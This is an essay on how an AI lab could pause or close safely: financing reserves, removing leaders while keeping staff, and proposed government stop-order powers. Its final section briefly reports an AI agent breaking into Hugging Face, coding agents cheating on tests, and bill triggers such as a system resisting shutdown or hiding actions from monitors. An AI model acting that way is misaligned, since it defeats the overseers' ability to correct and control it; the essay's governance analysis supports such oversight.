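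One reader imagined a rival's chief executive telling investors, the day after a lab closed, that AI had become so powerful that a competitor had shut itself down, and that the rival had a better safety technique. Others expected people to say that the lab had closed because it was losing. Some also doubted that a lab could close at all, since competitors might hire its staff and the government might demand its weights and chips.

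The objection that a shutdown would move work to rivals is strongest for customers. A good fallback plan makes this worse, because a hospital that switches smoothly to a competitor helps pay for that competitor's next model. But the dangerous research moves only if the researchers do. One reader thought that most of the benefit would come from the lab's researchers refusing to work on more capable models anywhere else. How much research moved would then depend on whether the staff agreed with the closure. Much of the work might end if they had chosen it, but if a board had imposed it, most of them would probably be at other labs within weeks.

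Another reader suggested that a lab could stop training larger models and keep serving the ones it has. This option, the second procedure in the table, avoids some of the drawbacks of closing. Hospitals keep their service, and customers' money pays for safety research instead of going to a rival. The essay similarly suggests that a lab could spend its whole budget on safety research and global coordination until the money ran out. Halting training would be a weaker signal than closing, because competitors could say the lab had merely fallen behind, but it would be much easier to reverse if the lab turned out to be wrong.

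No leading lab has offered to do either. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as saying the company would not slow down on its own, although it delayed a training run a month later. The essay asks labs that might close under other circumstances to name them and explain how anyone would know they would follow through. A lab could answer the second question by naming a custodian for its weights and having its critical customers practice the switch. If it closed without taking these steps, its creditors might sell the weights to the rival most willing to use them.

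## Paying for a pause or a wind-down

Even if every critical customer has a substitute, a lab that stops work still has to pay the people who guard its weights and the companies that own its machines. Closing could take many months, during which the lab would earn very little. If the money runs out before the lab has closed, creditors will decide what happens next, and they have no duty to care about safety.

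### How a pause uses up money

Stopping all service would end nearly all of a lab's revenue at once, while a release block or a training halt would cost it less at first. The computing bills continue in every case. Over the next seven to ten years, Anthropic owes Google a minimum of $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if the machines stand idle (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It can end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*), so Anthropic's own safety stop would not release it. Its contracts with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, are looser. They will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, but after early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. That would help Anthropic in a long halt, though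 it also lets a competitor withdraw the machines.

Missing a payment could make matters worse. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic defaults, the chipmaker Broadcom, which guarantees most of this debt, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. Broadcom and the investors also intend to finance machines for OpenAI, so a rival might train its models on the chips Anthropic had been leasing. One missed payment can also make many other debts due early, because loan agreements often let a lender demand repayment if the borrower defaults on a debt to someone else.

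New money may also depend on growth. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more and Amazon up to $15 billion, according to Zinner. But Google can defer funding tied to Anthropic's revenue targets, and Amazon pays in stages as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. A long halt could cause Anthropic to miss both the targets and the milestones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei has said the company plans its computing around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. That sensibly protects against weak demand, but a full stop would leave the company with much less revenue than slow growth would.

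### Reserves in other industries

Payment systems and clearing houses, which process trades for the whole financial system, must be able to pay for their own closure. Since 2012, CPMI-IOSCO, a pair of international committees of central banks and securities regulators, has required them to hold net assets worth at least six months of operating expenses, in cash or assets they can sell quickly. The money must come from shareholders or past profits, because borrowed money would have to be repaid. A European regulation sets the same minimum in law for important payment systems, in *Article 13 General business risk*.

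The operator holds this money itself, and its board decides when to use it. Draft guidance in CPMI-IOSCO's *FMIs’ management of general business risks and general business losses* (2025) treats six months of operating expenses as the minimum. An operator should also estimate what its wind-down would cost, including legal fees, payments to keep essential staff and charges for ending contracts, and hold the larger of the two amounts. It should set warning levels that trigger the wind-down while it can still afford to finish it.

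Many operators have not done this. CPMI-IOSCO's *Implementation monitoring of the PFMI* (2025) surveyed 34 of them and found that some simply held six months of expenses without working out what their plan would cost. A few counted money they also needed in case a member defaulted, and some had no suitable wind-down plan. A simple minimum is easy to check, but operators can use it as an excuse not to calculate the cost of their own plan.

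Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires an investment firm, under *MIFIDPRU 7.7 ICARA process*, to estimate the maximum amount of liquid assets it would need to operate in each quarter of the next year and to wind down in an orderly way. The firm must update the estimate immediately if its business changes materially. In its Wind-Down Planning Guide, the FCA also asks firms to consider what might force them to close and how long closing would take. The firm keeps the money, and its directors normally decide when to begin winding down. But the FCA usually expects an investment firm to begin once its capital falls below about three months of fixed costs, unless recovery is close.

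Firms tend to set aside too little for a pause or wind-down because they are optimistic. The Payments Association's *Wind-down planning for payments services providers and electronic money institutions* lists common weaknesses at payment firms, such as setting the amount by judgment instead of calculation, or citing a healthy cash balance without working out how much of it a closure would use. An AI lab with a very large bank balance could easily make the second mistake.

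Nuclear power companies have to save for a closure that may be decades away. In the United States, most reactor owners pay into a trust they do not control. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets an owner spend 3 percent of a standard amount on planning, and another 20 percent after the reactor has shut for good and the owner has submitted a plan. To spend more, the owner must provide a cost estimate for that site. Unlike the reserves of a payment system, this money is hard for managers to divert while business is good.

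Nuclear funds have still fallen short, because investments lost value or costs rose. After the 2008 crash, the commission questioned the owners of about two dozen American reactors about apparent shortfalls in their funds. In Britain, the National Audit Office reported in 2022 that the estimated cost of decommissioning one group of power stations had nearly doubled since 2004–05, to £23.5 billion. The government had put £5.1 billion into the stations' fund in 2020, and the fund had asked for another £5.6 billion. When a reactor closes early, its fund also loses years of contributions. A safety veto would nearly always come early too, so a lab cannot build up its reserve over thirty years.

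An outside trust seems the best of these arrangements for a lab. Managers could not spend the reserve on more chips, and creditors would find it harder to seize if the lab had paid in while it was solvent. Once the overseer ordered a stop, the trust could release money monthly, and only for listed purposes such as security, critical services and computing bills. The FCA's rule about updating the estimate is also worth copying, because a lab's costs can double in a year.

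### How long Anthropic's money would last

Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, gave Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. Operating costs were therefore about $15 billion, the other 89 percent of revenue. A reserve to cover six months of these costs would be about $30 billion. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, enough to cover nearly nine quarters with no revenue.

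Anthropic's November 2 filing changes the cost figure. Rijo reported that it showed revenue of $16.956 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so costs were $17.5 billion. The adjusted margin of 11 percent would have meant a profit of about $1.9 billion, so it leaves out about $2.4 billion of costs. A $2.0 billion charge for matching donations probably accounts for most of that. The adjusted figure must still include the $5.0 billion Anthropic spent on computing at short notice, because that is more than the total left out.

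The donation charge used no cash, so a reserve doesn't have to cover it. Without that charge, quarterly costs were about $15.5 billion, close to the adjusted figure. The two figures won't be this close at every lab, because adjusted figures often leave out the cost of paying staff in shares. A lab may have to replace some of those shares with cash after a veto.

Anthropic also has much more money now. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. On November 20, it announced that it had received $91.6 billion from its public share sale and $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The total is $249.5 billion, before subtracting fees and any spending since September.

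The computing commitments have also grown. Mowshowitz put them at roughly $800 billion in October, and the November 10 filing listed $900.9 billion in total purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing. Adding payments on these commitments to the quarterly costs would count some computing twice, because the third-quarter costs already included $9.9 billion for computing and infrastructure. Excluding that $9.9 billion and the donation charge, the company's costs were about $5.7 billion a quarter.

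The answer then depends on when the commitments fall due. EconoTimes reports that the filing schedules $70.7 billion for the first twelve months, or $17.7 billion a quarter, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year, payments average $29.3 billion a quarter from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Spreading the commitments evenly from October 2026 to the end of 2045 would mean $11.7 billion a quarter. The table assumes no revenue, no new funding and no savings.

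| Basis for the estimate | Cost per quarter | Six-month reserve | September cash would last | Cash after the share sale would last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted costs | $15.0bn | $30bn | 8.8 quarters | 16.7 quarters |
| Costs in the filing, without the donation charge | $15.5bn | $31bn | 8.5 quarters | 16.1 quarters |
| Other costs plus commitments, paid evenly | $17.4bn | $35bn | 7.6 quarters | 14.4 quarters |
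| Other costs plus commitments, on the filed schedule | $23.3bn, then $35.0bn | $47bn, then $70bn | 5.1 quarters | 8.5 quarters |

Even on the filed schedule, Anthropic could survive about two years without revenue. An executive who claimed in December 2026 that a three-month halt would bankrupt the company would therefore be wrong, unless the halt triggered defaults or other early payments. Other labs may have much less money, and Anthropic's position will weaken as it spends its cash on computing.

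The filed schedule also shows that a reserve equal to six months of a lab's current expenses would be too small. It would hold $31 billion, less than half of what six months would cost from late 2027. A lab should instead base its reserve on the commitments it has already signed for the coming years.

Anthropic would still have some revenue during a training halt. If it lost half its third-quarter revenue, its money would last about 11 quarters on the filed schedule. If it kept all its customers but revenue stopped growing, the money would last until late 2030. Its prospectus acknowledges that it has signed contracts it can afford only by growing. Even a halt that kept revenue level would therefore eventually become unsustainable, though the overseer would have years to act.

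### Making the bill smaller

A lab can also arrange for its costs to fall after a veto, but whoever takes on the risk instead will charge for it. No market for these terms exists, so the prices here are rough estimates that show how the charges would arise.

A computing contract could suspend payments after a safety stop. The minimum payments to Google average about $16.5 billion a year, by Sean's calculation. If the clause allowed a six-month suspension, the chance of a stop was 5 percent a year, and Google could recover half of the lost payments by renting the machines to others, its expected loss would be about $206 million a year, or 1.25 percent of the bill. Google would probably charge more, because it can't check the chance of a stop and the lab might present a fall in demand as a safety problem. Requiring the outside reviewer to confirm the stop would help prevent such false claims.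 But the clause would give a powerful supplier and shareholder a new reason to oppose the veto. Paying the supplier from a reserve during the stop avoids this.

Resale rights would let the lab rent out machines it had stopped using. In the first year of the filed schedule, reselling half of the computing at 70 percent of its cost would bring in about $6.2 billion a quarter. The supplier might ask for a share of the proceeds and the right to refuse a buyer. In late 2026 the lab might have made a profit on resale, since Anthropic was paying much more for computing at short notice than under its multi-year contracts. However, the most eager buyers would be other AI labs, which might use the machines for the work that the overseer had just stopped. The contract should therefore limit resale to uses that the overseer approves, though this would lower the price. The market would also be much weaker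 if a public authority had stopped every lab at once.

A lab could sell bonds that turn into shares when the overseer uses the veto, much like a bank's loss-absorbing debt. The lab would already have the money when the veto was used, and would no longer have to repay it. Investors would want higher interest for taking this risk. In the chip lease that Epoch AI describes, lenders accepted 5.75 percent on debt with Broadcom's support and wanted 8.5 percent on lower-ranking debt without it. If bondholders asked for the same extra 2.75 percentage points to accept conversion, $20 billion of bonds would cost $550 million more a year. They might ask for more, because they would receive shares just as the price was falling. The conversion also needs a clear trigger, or the bondholders may sue, as Credit Suisse's did.

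The cheapest arrangement is probably a line of credit that the lab can still draw on after a veto. Anthropic had $14.8 billion of undrawn credit in September, but lenders often reserve the right to refuse a loan after a serious change in the borrower's business. A bank would charge extra to waive that right after a veto. At an annual fee of 1 percent, $20 billion of credit would cost $200 million a year. Holding the same sum in cash would cost $1.2 billion a year if the cash earned 4 percent and investors expected 10 percent.

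| Arrangement | Who charges | Rough yearly price | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended computing payments | The cloud supplier or equipment lender | At least 1.25 percent of the bill | The supplier gains a reason to oppose the veto |
| Resale of capacity | The supplier, through a share of the proceeds | Little until a stop | A rival may use the machines for the stopped work |
| $20bn of bonds that convert to shares | Bondholders | $550 million or more | It cancels only its own debt |
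| $20bn of protected credit | Banks | About $200 million | The lab has to repay it |
| $20bn in cash | Shareholders, through lower returns | About $1.2 billion | Managers may spend it unless a trust holds it |

Credit suits a short pause, after which the lab expects to earn money again. It is a bad way to pay for a closure, because a lab that never reopens cannot repay the loan. The lab should therefore hold cash to cover the costs of guarding the weights and moving critical customers, while credit and resale could cover part of the computing bill.

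### If rivals carry no reserve

One objection to a reserve is that a careful lab will fall behind if it sets aside money that its rivals spend on chips. A $47 billion reserve would pay for about eight months of Anthropic's computing commitments in the first year. On the same assumptions about returns, holding it would cost shareholders about $2.8 billion a year, or 4 percent of revenue at the third-quarter pace. A lab that believes a few months' lead could decide the race would find it hard to set aside that much money.

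For Anthropic in late 2026, the immediate cost would be much lower, because it already has the cash and could not spend it all at once. The reserve would start to constrain the company when it wanted that money for its next data centers. It would also start to matter to the overseer then, because a promise to keep plenty of cash is easy to honor while the company has no better use for it.

A smaller reserve could pay for the stops an overseer is most likely to order. In the first year of the filed schedule, a 90-day training halt would leave Anthropic about $6.4 billion short if revenue held steady and about $15 billion short if it halved. Putting $15 billion in trust would make the overseer's milder powers credible at a third of the price of the larger reserve. It would not pay for a closure, so the lab would need to add to it over time.

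A rule that applied to every frontier lab would remove most of the handicap. Nuclear regulators can impose one because a reactor needs a license, and financial regulators apply the six-month minimum to all important payment systems and clearing houses. Those industries still complain about the cost. The World Federation of Exchanges objected that CPMI-IOSCO's draft guidance would in practice create new capital requirements, with little evidence that it would make the financial system more stable. AI labs would probably say the same, with more justification, since nobody has yet had to wind one down.

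A common rule would affect labs differently. Google could use money from its advertising business to pay for a pause at its AI division, while a young company would have to raise the whole reserve from investors. The rule could accept a binding guarantee from a parent company and set each lab's reserve according to its own commitments, so a lab with small contracts would need only a small reserve. Until such a rule exists, a lab could set aside enough for a 90-day halt now and promise to increase it when its main competitors do the same.

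## Removing leaders without losing the staff

A reserve can cover engineers' salaries during a halt, but it can't make them work for a new chief executive. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but they had to reinstate him after most of the staff threatened to follow him. To make a dismissal last, an overseer has to know why staff side with a leader and finish most of the work of the dismissal before they hear about it.

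### Why staff side with a leader

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned note in the *Harvard Law Review*, focuses on money. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their missions from shareholders, then gave shares to employees and suppliers with far more leverage, whom it calls "superstakeholders". Engineers can stop the work if they are unhappy, while investors can only sell their shares. Employees at most companies have a reason for caution because they may lose their jobs if a gamble fails, but AI researchers have little fear of layoffs while rivals compete to hire them.

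A sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The dismissal came between those two valuations, and outside investors then considered whether to value the company's shares at zero. The note's account of how much this financial stake influenced the staff is explicitly speculative.

Loyalty and shared beliefs are harder to measure. Field describes an online campaign in which hundreds of employees posted hearts for Altman, many adding that "OpenAI is nothing without its people". The employees' letter accused the directors of undermining "our mission and company", while the directors said they were defending the mission. People who joined a lab to build powerful AI under a particular leader may see that leader's dismissal as a judgment on their own work.

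Staff also leave when there is no dispute about safety. In January 2026 Mira Murati, head of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, dismissed its technology chief, Barret Zoph. OpenAI announced the same day that it had hired Zoph and two other founding researchers. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) says that two more departures were reported a day later. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise", and they suggest that a shortage of computing also contributed. Murati named a successor in the post that announced the dismissal (Neowin, *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move*, 2026), but this did not prevent the later departures. OpenAI said it had been working on the hiring for weeks, so the dismissal probably caused few of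 the departures. The case mainly shows how fast a rival can hire staff it has already chosen.

### Evidence from other companies

Noam Wasserman's *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008) studied 212 American startups and found that half the founders were no longer chief executive after three years. Four out of five founders who gave up the post did so under pressure. Michael Ewens and Matt Marx's *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (2018) found that replacing a founder improved a startup's performance. Startups that replaced a founder did worse on a simple comparison, but struggling startups are also the most likely to replace one. To isolate the effect of replacement, the paper used changes to non-compete laws in 14 states, which made outside executives easier or harder to hire. Its evidence comes from investors who chose the timing and wanted commercial success, so it is weak evidence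 about a dismissal on safety grounds.

Losing a founder without warning is much worse. In *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2013), Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide examined more than 500 Norwegian firms whose founder had died. Sales fell by about 60 percent and employment by about 17 percent. Most of these firms were small, and a founder who has died cannot help with the handover, but the contrast with planned replacements suggests that preparation helps.

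Research on teams helps explain why a rival would want to hire a whole group. Boris Groysberg and colleagues followed 1,052 star stock analysts at American investment banks and found that those who changed employers performed about 20 percent worse on average afterward. A later analysis by Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda (2008) found no significant decline among analysts who moved with colleagues. Losing a collaborator also hurts the people left behind. Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell (2018) used American tax and patent records to study inventors whose collaborator had died young. Eight years later, the survivors' citation-weighted patents were down 15 percent and their earnings were down 4 percent. If AI researchers are similar, displacement will be highest when teams leave together. An overseer should therefore try to keep several working teams intact, even if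 a few famous individuals leave.

### The order of a dismissal

The timings below are illustrative.

| Step | Time before the announcement | Who learns of it | Risk of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain independent lawyers | Permanently in place | The overseer | Low, because the arrangement signals nothing |
| Collect and check evidence | Ten to three weeks | An outside investigator and some witnesses | Moderate, because witnesses may guess the purpose |
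| Get the outside reviewer's agreement | Two weeks | A few experts | Low if they have no ties to the lab |
| Fix the interim leader's powers and sign up a successor | One week | One or two candidates | High, because a candidate who declines still knows |
| Vote | The evening before | Nobody new | Low, unless a member warns the leader |
| Brief the computing supplier and key staff | Two hours | About 30 people | Very high, so the announcement must be ready |
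| Announce and publish the case | None | Everyone | None |

If each person who knows has a 2 percent chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of them leaks is about 10 percent with five people and 45 percent with thirty. The large briefing therefore has to come last.

The overseer needs lawyers first because executives will use the law against it. Fried and Reiter recount that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". Helen Toner later accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore Altman, according to Fortune (2023). Directors who already had a written opinion from their own lawyers could have answered such arguments with more confidence. The overseer also needs a legal budget that the chief executive cannot cut.

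Secrecy can damage the evidence. Ilya Sutskever sent his memo to the outside directors by disappearing email because he worried about leaks and thought that Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear" if he learned of the discussions. But Sutskever had left much of the memo unchecked, and in his deposition he said he had since learned that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". An outside firm could conduct a yearly review of how honestly managers report to the overseer, so that its interviews would not reveal a planned dismissal. The review should also put any serious complaint to the chief executive and record the answer. This partly follows the advice in Charan's *The Real Lessons of OpenAI Are About Talent* to deal with disputes early and not surprise anyone, since the leader would have had warnings but would not know the date of the dismissal.

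OpenAI's board named Murati interim chief executive before securing her support. By Toner's account in Field, she told the directors she did not want the job unless they could "legitimize" the decision. A successor should sign an acceptance beforehand and agree on what to tell the staff, and the overseer should have a second candidate. The appointment also has to limit the interim leader's powers, because Murati's messages with Altman that weekend refer to her having rehired him. An interim leader needs authority to pay staff, keep services running and reassure customers, but should need the overseer's consent to rehire the dismissed leader, transfer model weights or restart halted work.

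The overseer should call the computing supplier after the vote to remove a leader, when the decision is final, and ask it to confirm that the machines will stay on. Altman once said that losing Microsoft's servers would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed". Microsoft's Satya Nadella testified that a director should have contacted him before Altman's dismissal, according to Courthouse News. But he also told the court that he wanted to protect Microsoft's investment, and a week's notice would have given him time to oppose the board. At a listed company such as Anthropic, whose suppliers also own shares, anyone who hears the news early must agree to keep it secret and not trade on it.

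*OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023) quotes experts who criticized the board for announcing Altman's removal on a Friday, which left employees no time to talk through the change. Bank regulators like Fridays because most markets then close, but rivals can hire a lab's engineers all weekend, so a Tuesday morning would suit a lab better. The same experts were astonished that the board had excluded its own chair, Greg Brockman, though telling him would probably have meant telling Altman. A trust or committee with no executives among its members does not have to choose between excluding a member and alerting the CEO.

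An overseer should have its public case ready when it announces a leader's removal. OpenAI's staff were told only that Altman's dismissal did not concern "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices", which made it very hard to defend as a safety decision. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives then told the directors that they would quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes. An overseer could publish the investigator's findings and the leader's reply, leaving out private details and accusations it could not defend in court. An accusation alone achieves little. When the press reported Thinking Machines' reasons for dismissing Zoph, OpenAI simply told its staff that it did not share the concerns.

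### Paying and binding the staff

The law limits what a lab can do to keep people. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids nearly all contracts that stop people from working for a competitor.

| Tool | California's non-compete ban | Competition law | US bankruptcy law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for staying after a removal | Allowed if the lab pays it afterward | No difficulty if the lab acts alone | Strict limits for executives; a court must usually approve other new bonuses |
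| Share sale that a veto cannot cancel | Allowed | No difficulty | The lab's own promise may be worthless |
| Safety duties in employment terms | Allowed while people work for the lab | No difficulty | Useful only while people stay |
| Investors and suppliers agree not to hire the team | Doubtful | Often illegal between rival employers | The limits on retention pay do not apply |

The simplest way to keep staff after a leader is removed is to pay them a bonus for staying. Offering 300 people an average of $5 million each to stay for a year would cost $1.5 billion, or about 0.6 percent of the cash Anthropic had after its share sale. Since January 2026, California has restricted contracts that make workers repay money if they leave, so the lab should pay the bonus only after staff have stayed. The bonus should replace only part of what staff expect to lose from the removal, or they would gain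 from getting their leader dismissed. It would do little to keep somebody whose shares are worth billions.

Bankruptcy law is stricter about executives. Since 2005, a bankrupt company has been allowed to pay them to stay only if a court finds that they have a genuine competing offer and are essential to the business, and the law caps the amount. Companies often avoid this rule by paying before they file. The US Government Accountability Office (2021) found that 42 companies did this in one year, paying about $165 million. A lab could more defensibly put the staff's bonuses in an outside trust while it was solvent.

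A guaranteed share sale protects employees' wealth more directly. Suppose an engineer owns shares worth $8 million and expects a leader's dismissal to halve the price. A guaranteed right to sell half of them at 80 percent of the old price would leave the engineer with $5.2 million instead of $4 million. The buyer should be an investor that has given up the right to withdraw after a change of leaders, or a trust that already holds the cash, because shareholders come last in a bankruptcy. But people who have cashed out have less reason to stay, so the guarantee should cover only part of their shares.

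Employment terms can require staff to follow a halt, protect the weights and hand over their work, but they cannot force anyone to stay. California law restrains executives who recruit for a rival while still in office. In *Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen* (1966), the state's supreme court held that a publisher's president had breached his duty by secretly helping a competitor hire his staff. That ruling would not stop a dismissed leader from recruiting afterward.

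*Amoral Drift* suggests giving staff more shares if the lab meets its safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. Carrying out a halt properly could count as meeting a goal. The note describes serious difficulties with this, since somebody has to measure safety and a dangerous decision may cause harm long after a typical three-year award has paid out. It also cites research that found executives nearly always met their social and environmental targets, which suggests that companies set them too low. An outside body such as Anthropic's trust would be a better judge than a board under pressure. The note also suggests paying staff in cash raised from bonds that convert into shares if the lab abandons its mission, but expresses doubt that enough investors would buy them.

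A no-hire agreement is meant to prevent the kind of offer that did the most damage in 2023, but it is the weakest tool legally. Since 2024, California's ban on contracts that restrict where people can work has explicitly been able to cover contracts the worker never signed. American prosecutors can treat an agreement between employers not to hire each other's staff as a crime, unless it is necessary for a genuine partnership. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million in 2015 to settle employees' claims over such agreements. In 2025 the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million, partly for a no-hire arrangement that began as limited clauses in a shareholders' agreement.

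A clause that barred a supplier for six months from hiring a whole team, but let individuals apply on their own, would have a better chance in court. It would still bind only the companies that signed it. The overseer might achieve more by guaranteeing that the supplier can keep using the lab's models under new leaders, which would give the supplier less reason to hire the team.

### How finance removes managers

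American bank regulators can remove a bank's director or officer and ban that person from the whole industry. They must show that the person committed misconduct, that it caused a loss, put depositors at risk or brought personal gain, and that it involved dishonesty or a willful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. They can suspend the person immediately if the bank needs protection, and the person then has ten days to ask a court to lift the suspension. Because the ban covers the whole industry, staff cannot follow a removed manager to another bank. A lab's overseer can remove leaders only from its own lab, so staff could follow them to another one. When a large bank fails, the FDIC can also replace its leaders from a list of candidates it has already vetted.

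Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in 2016, assigns responsibility to individuals before anything goes wrong. Regulators approve each senior manager in advance, and a written statement lists the manager's responsibilities. If the bank breaks the rules in one of those areas, regulators can penalize the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023, for example, they fined TSB's former technology chief £81,620 over the bank's failed computer migration. Such cases have been rare, and a fine of that size would not worry the head of an AI lab.

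The written statements are still worth copying. A lab could state in writing which executive must report test results honestly to the overseer and which must carry out a halt. A documented breach of a specific duty would have been easier to explain to OpenAI's staff than a general lack of candor.

Succession planning has worked well at banks. When Jes Staley resigned as chief executive of Barclays in November 2021 over the preliminary findings of a regulatory investigation, the bank named his successor the same day. The board had identified the successor as its preferred candidate more than a year earlier, and staff did not leave en masse. But Staley had not founded Barclays, and few of its staff had joined because of him.

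### Hearing staff without giving them a veto

Some would say the staff revolt of 2023 was a useful check on directors who had rushed their investigation. Employees may also know things that outside directors, who visit mainly for meetings, do not. An overseer that could ignore employees completely would make more mistakes.

But the staff had hardly seen the evidence, so their revolt was a poor test of it. Sutskever changed sides out of fear for the company and called his reversal "a Hail Mary", Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported. The letter also left the other signers' reasons unclear.

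A secret ballot could reveal such reasons. Within ten days of a dismissal, an outside firm could ask employees whether the published case is wrong or incomplete, whether they would work for the successor, and whether they would stay if most of their colleagues did. The firm should publish the answers about the evidence but give the answers about leaving only to the overseer, because publishing those could set off an exodus. If most employees disputed the facts, a panel that had not approved the dismissal would have two weeks to examine their objections. It could reverse the decision only if the evidence no longer met the veto's written conditions, regardless of how many people threatened to leave.

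This would give employees less power than the votes Anthropic's staff already hold. They could have more say over who becomes the permanent chief executive. The overseer could approve two or three candidates and let the staff choose among them, which would give the new leader some of the loyalty the old one had.

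## Giving a public authority the power to take over

Even if an overseer replaces the chief executive and keeps most of the staff, people outside the lab can still destroy it. During a halt, a cloud supplier can demand its minimum payments, and a rival can hire researchers to continue the work the overseer has stopped. A hospital that relies on the lab may find that nobody has promised to keep its service running. A trust or board committee can negotiate about these things beforehand, but it can't compel anyone who refuses. A legislature can give a public authority the power to do so. Bank resolution law, for example, can stop thousands of a failing bank's trading partners from cancelling their contracts.

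An official who only has the power to stop a lab can order it to switch off a model or halt its work. That official has much the same problem as a private overseer, because the order may destroy the company and the official can do little to prevent that. A power to run the lab would let the official, or someone they appoint, take control of the company, pay its staff and keep its services going. This takes money, managers who understand the models, and legal control over the lab's contracts, whereas stopping a model takes an order and a few engineers.

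The US government already has some power to stop models, as its June 2026 order against Anthropic showed. But *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) presents the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that no coherent legal framework governs when officials should use that power. Several later proposals would supply some rules.

### Proposals for stop orders

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after any of these incidents:

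- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement.

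The test for deaths and damage applies only after the harm has happened, whereas bank regulators can act on a likely failure. The test for unintended goals is extremely broad. A coding agent that cheats on its tests is pursuing a goal nobody intended, so an official looking for an incident at a large lab could probably find one most weeks. The main limit on the official is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

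The bill also has gaps in coverage. It applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, that the company offers to others, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. Read strictly, this excludes a model in its first year on sale, although the Secretary could change the definitions by rule. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. None of the actions listed in the bill concerns training.

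A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. It would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records, tell users about the order, and confirm its compliance, which officials would then check.

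Defying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $184 million a day, so a leading lab could treat the fine as an expense. The bill also lets the Attorney General seek a court order, which would be the government's stronger tool.

Lawyers and technologists writing for the University of Florida (2026) argue that a kill switch would not fix the problem its supporters worry about, and that regulation should focus on testing, secure design and resilience. They are probably right about an AI system that has already escaped its developer's control, because the switch belongs to the developer. But most vetoes would concern a model that the company can still turn off but would prefer to keep running.

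In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent testing and let the government block or delay dangerous releases, Quartz reported. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations by companies that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. The framework names four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development.

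By October, Anthropic was discussing a narrower power with lawmakers, according to Politico reporting relayed in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model* (Wilkins, 2026). The government could act only if a model threatened to kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or to cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The list of risks no longer included AI-accelerated development, which may be the hardest of the four to connect to a number of deaths. An independent monitor working under the Commerce Department would have 72 hours to report such a danger. Commerce would decide whether to take the evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to stop the model.

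Anthropic's thresholds count harm that might happen, so its version could stop a model before anyone died. The House bill's thresholds of 10 deaths and $100 million look stricter, but they count harm that has already happened. The larger difference is that Anthropic would have a judge review the case before the order is issued instead of afterward. That protects a lab from an official with a grudge. But it also gives the lab time to dispute the evidence while the model is still running, and the judge would have to evaluate a forecast that experts may disagree about.

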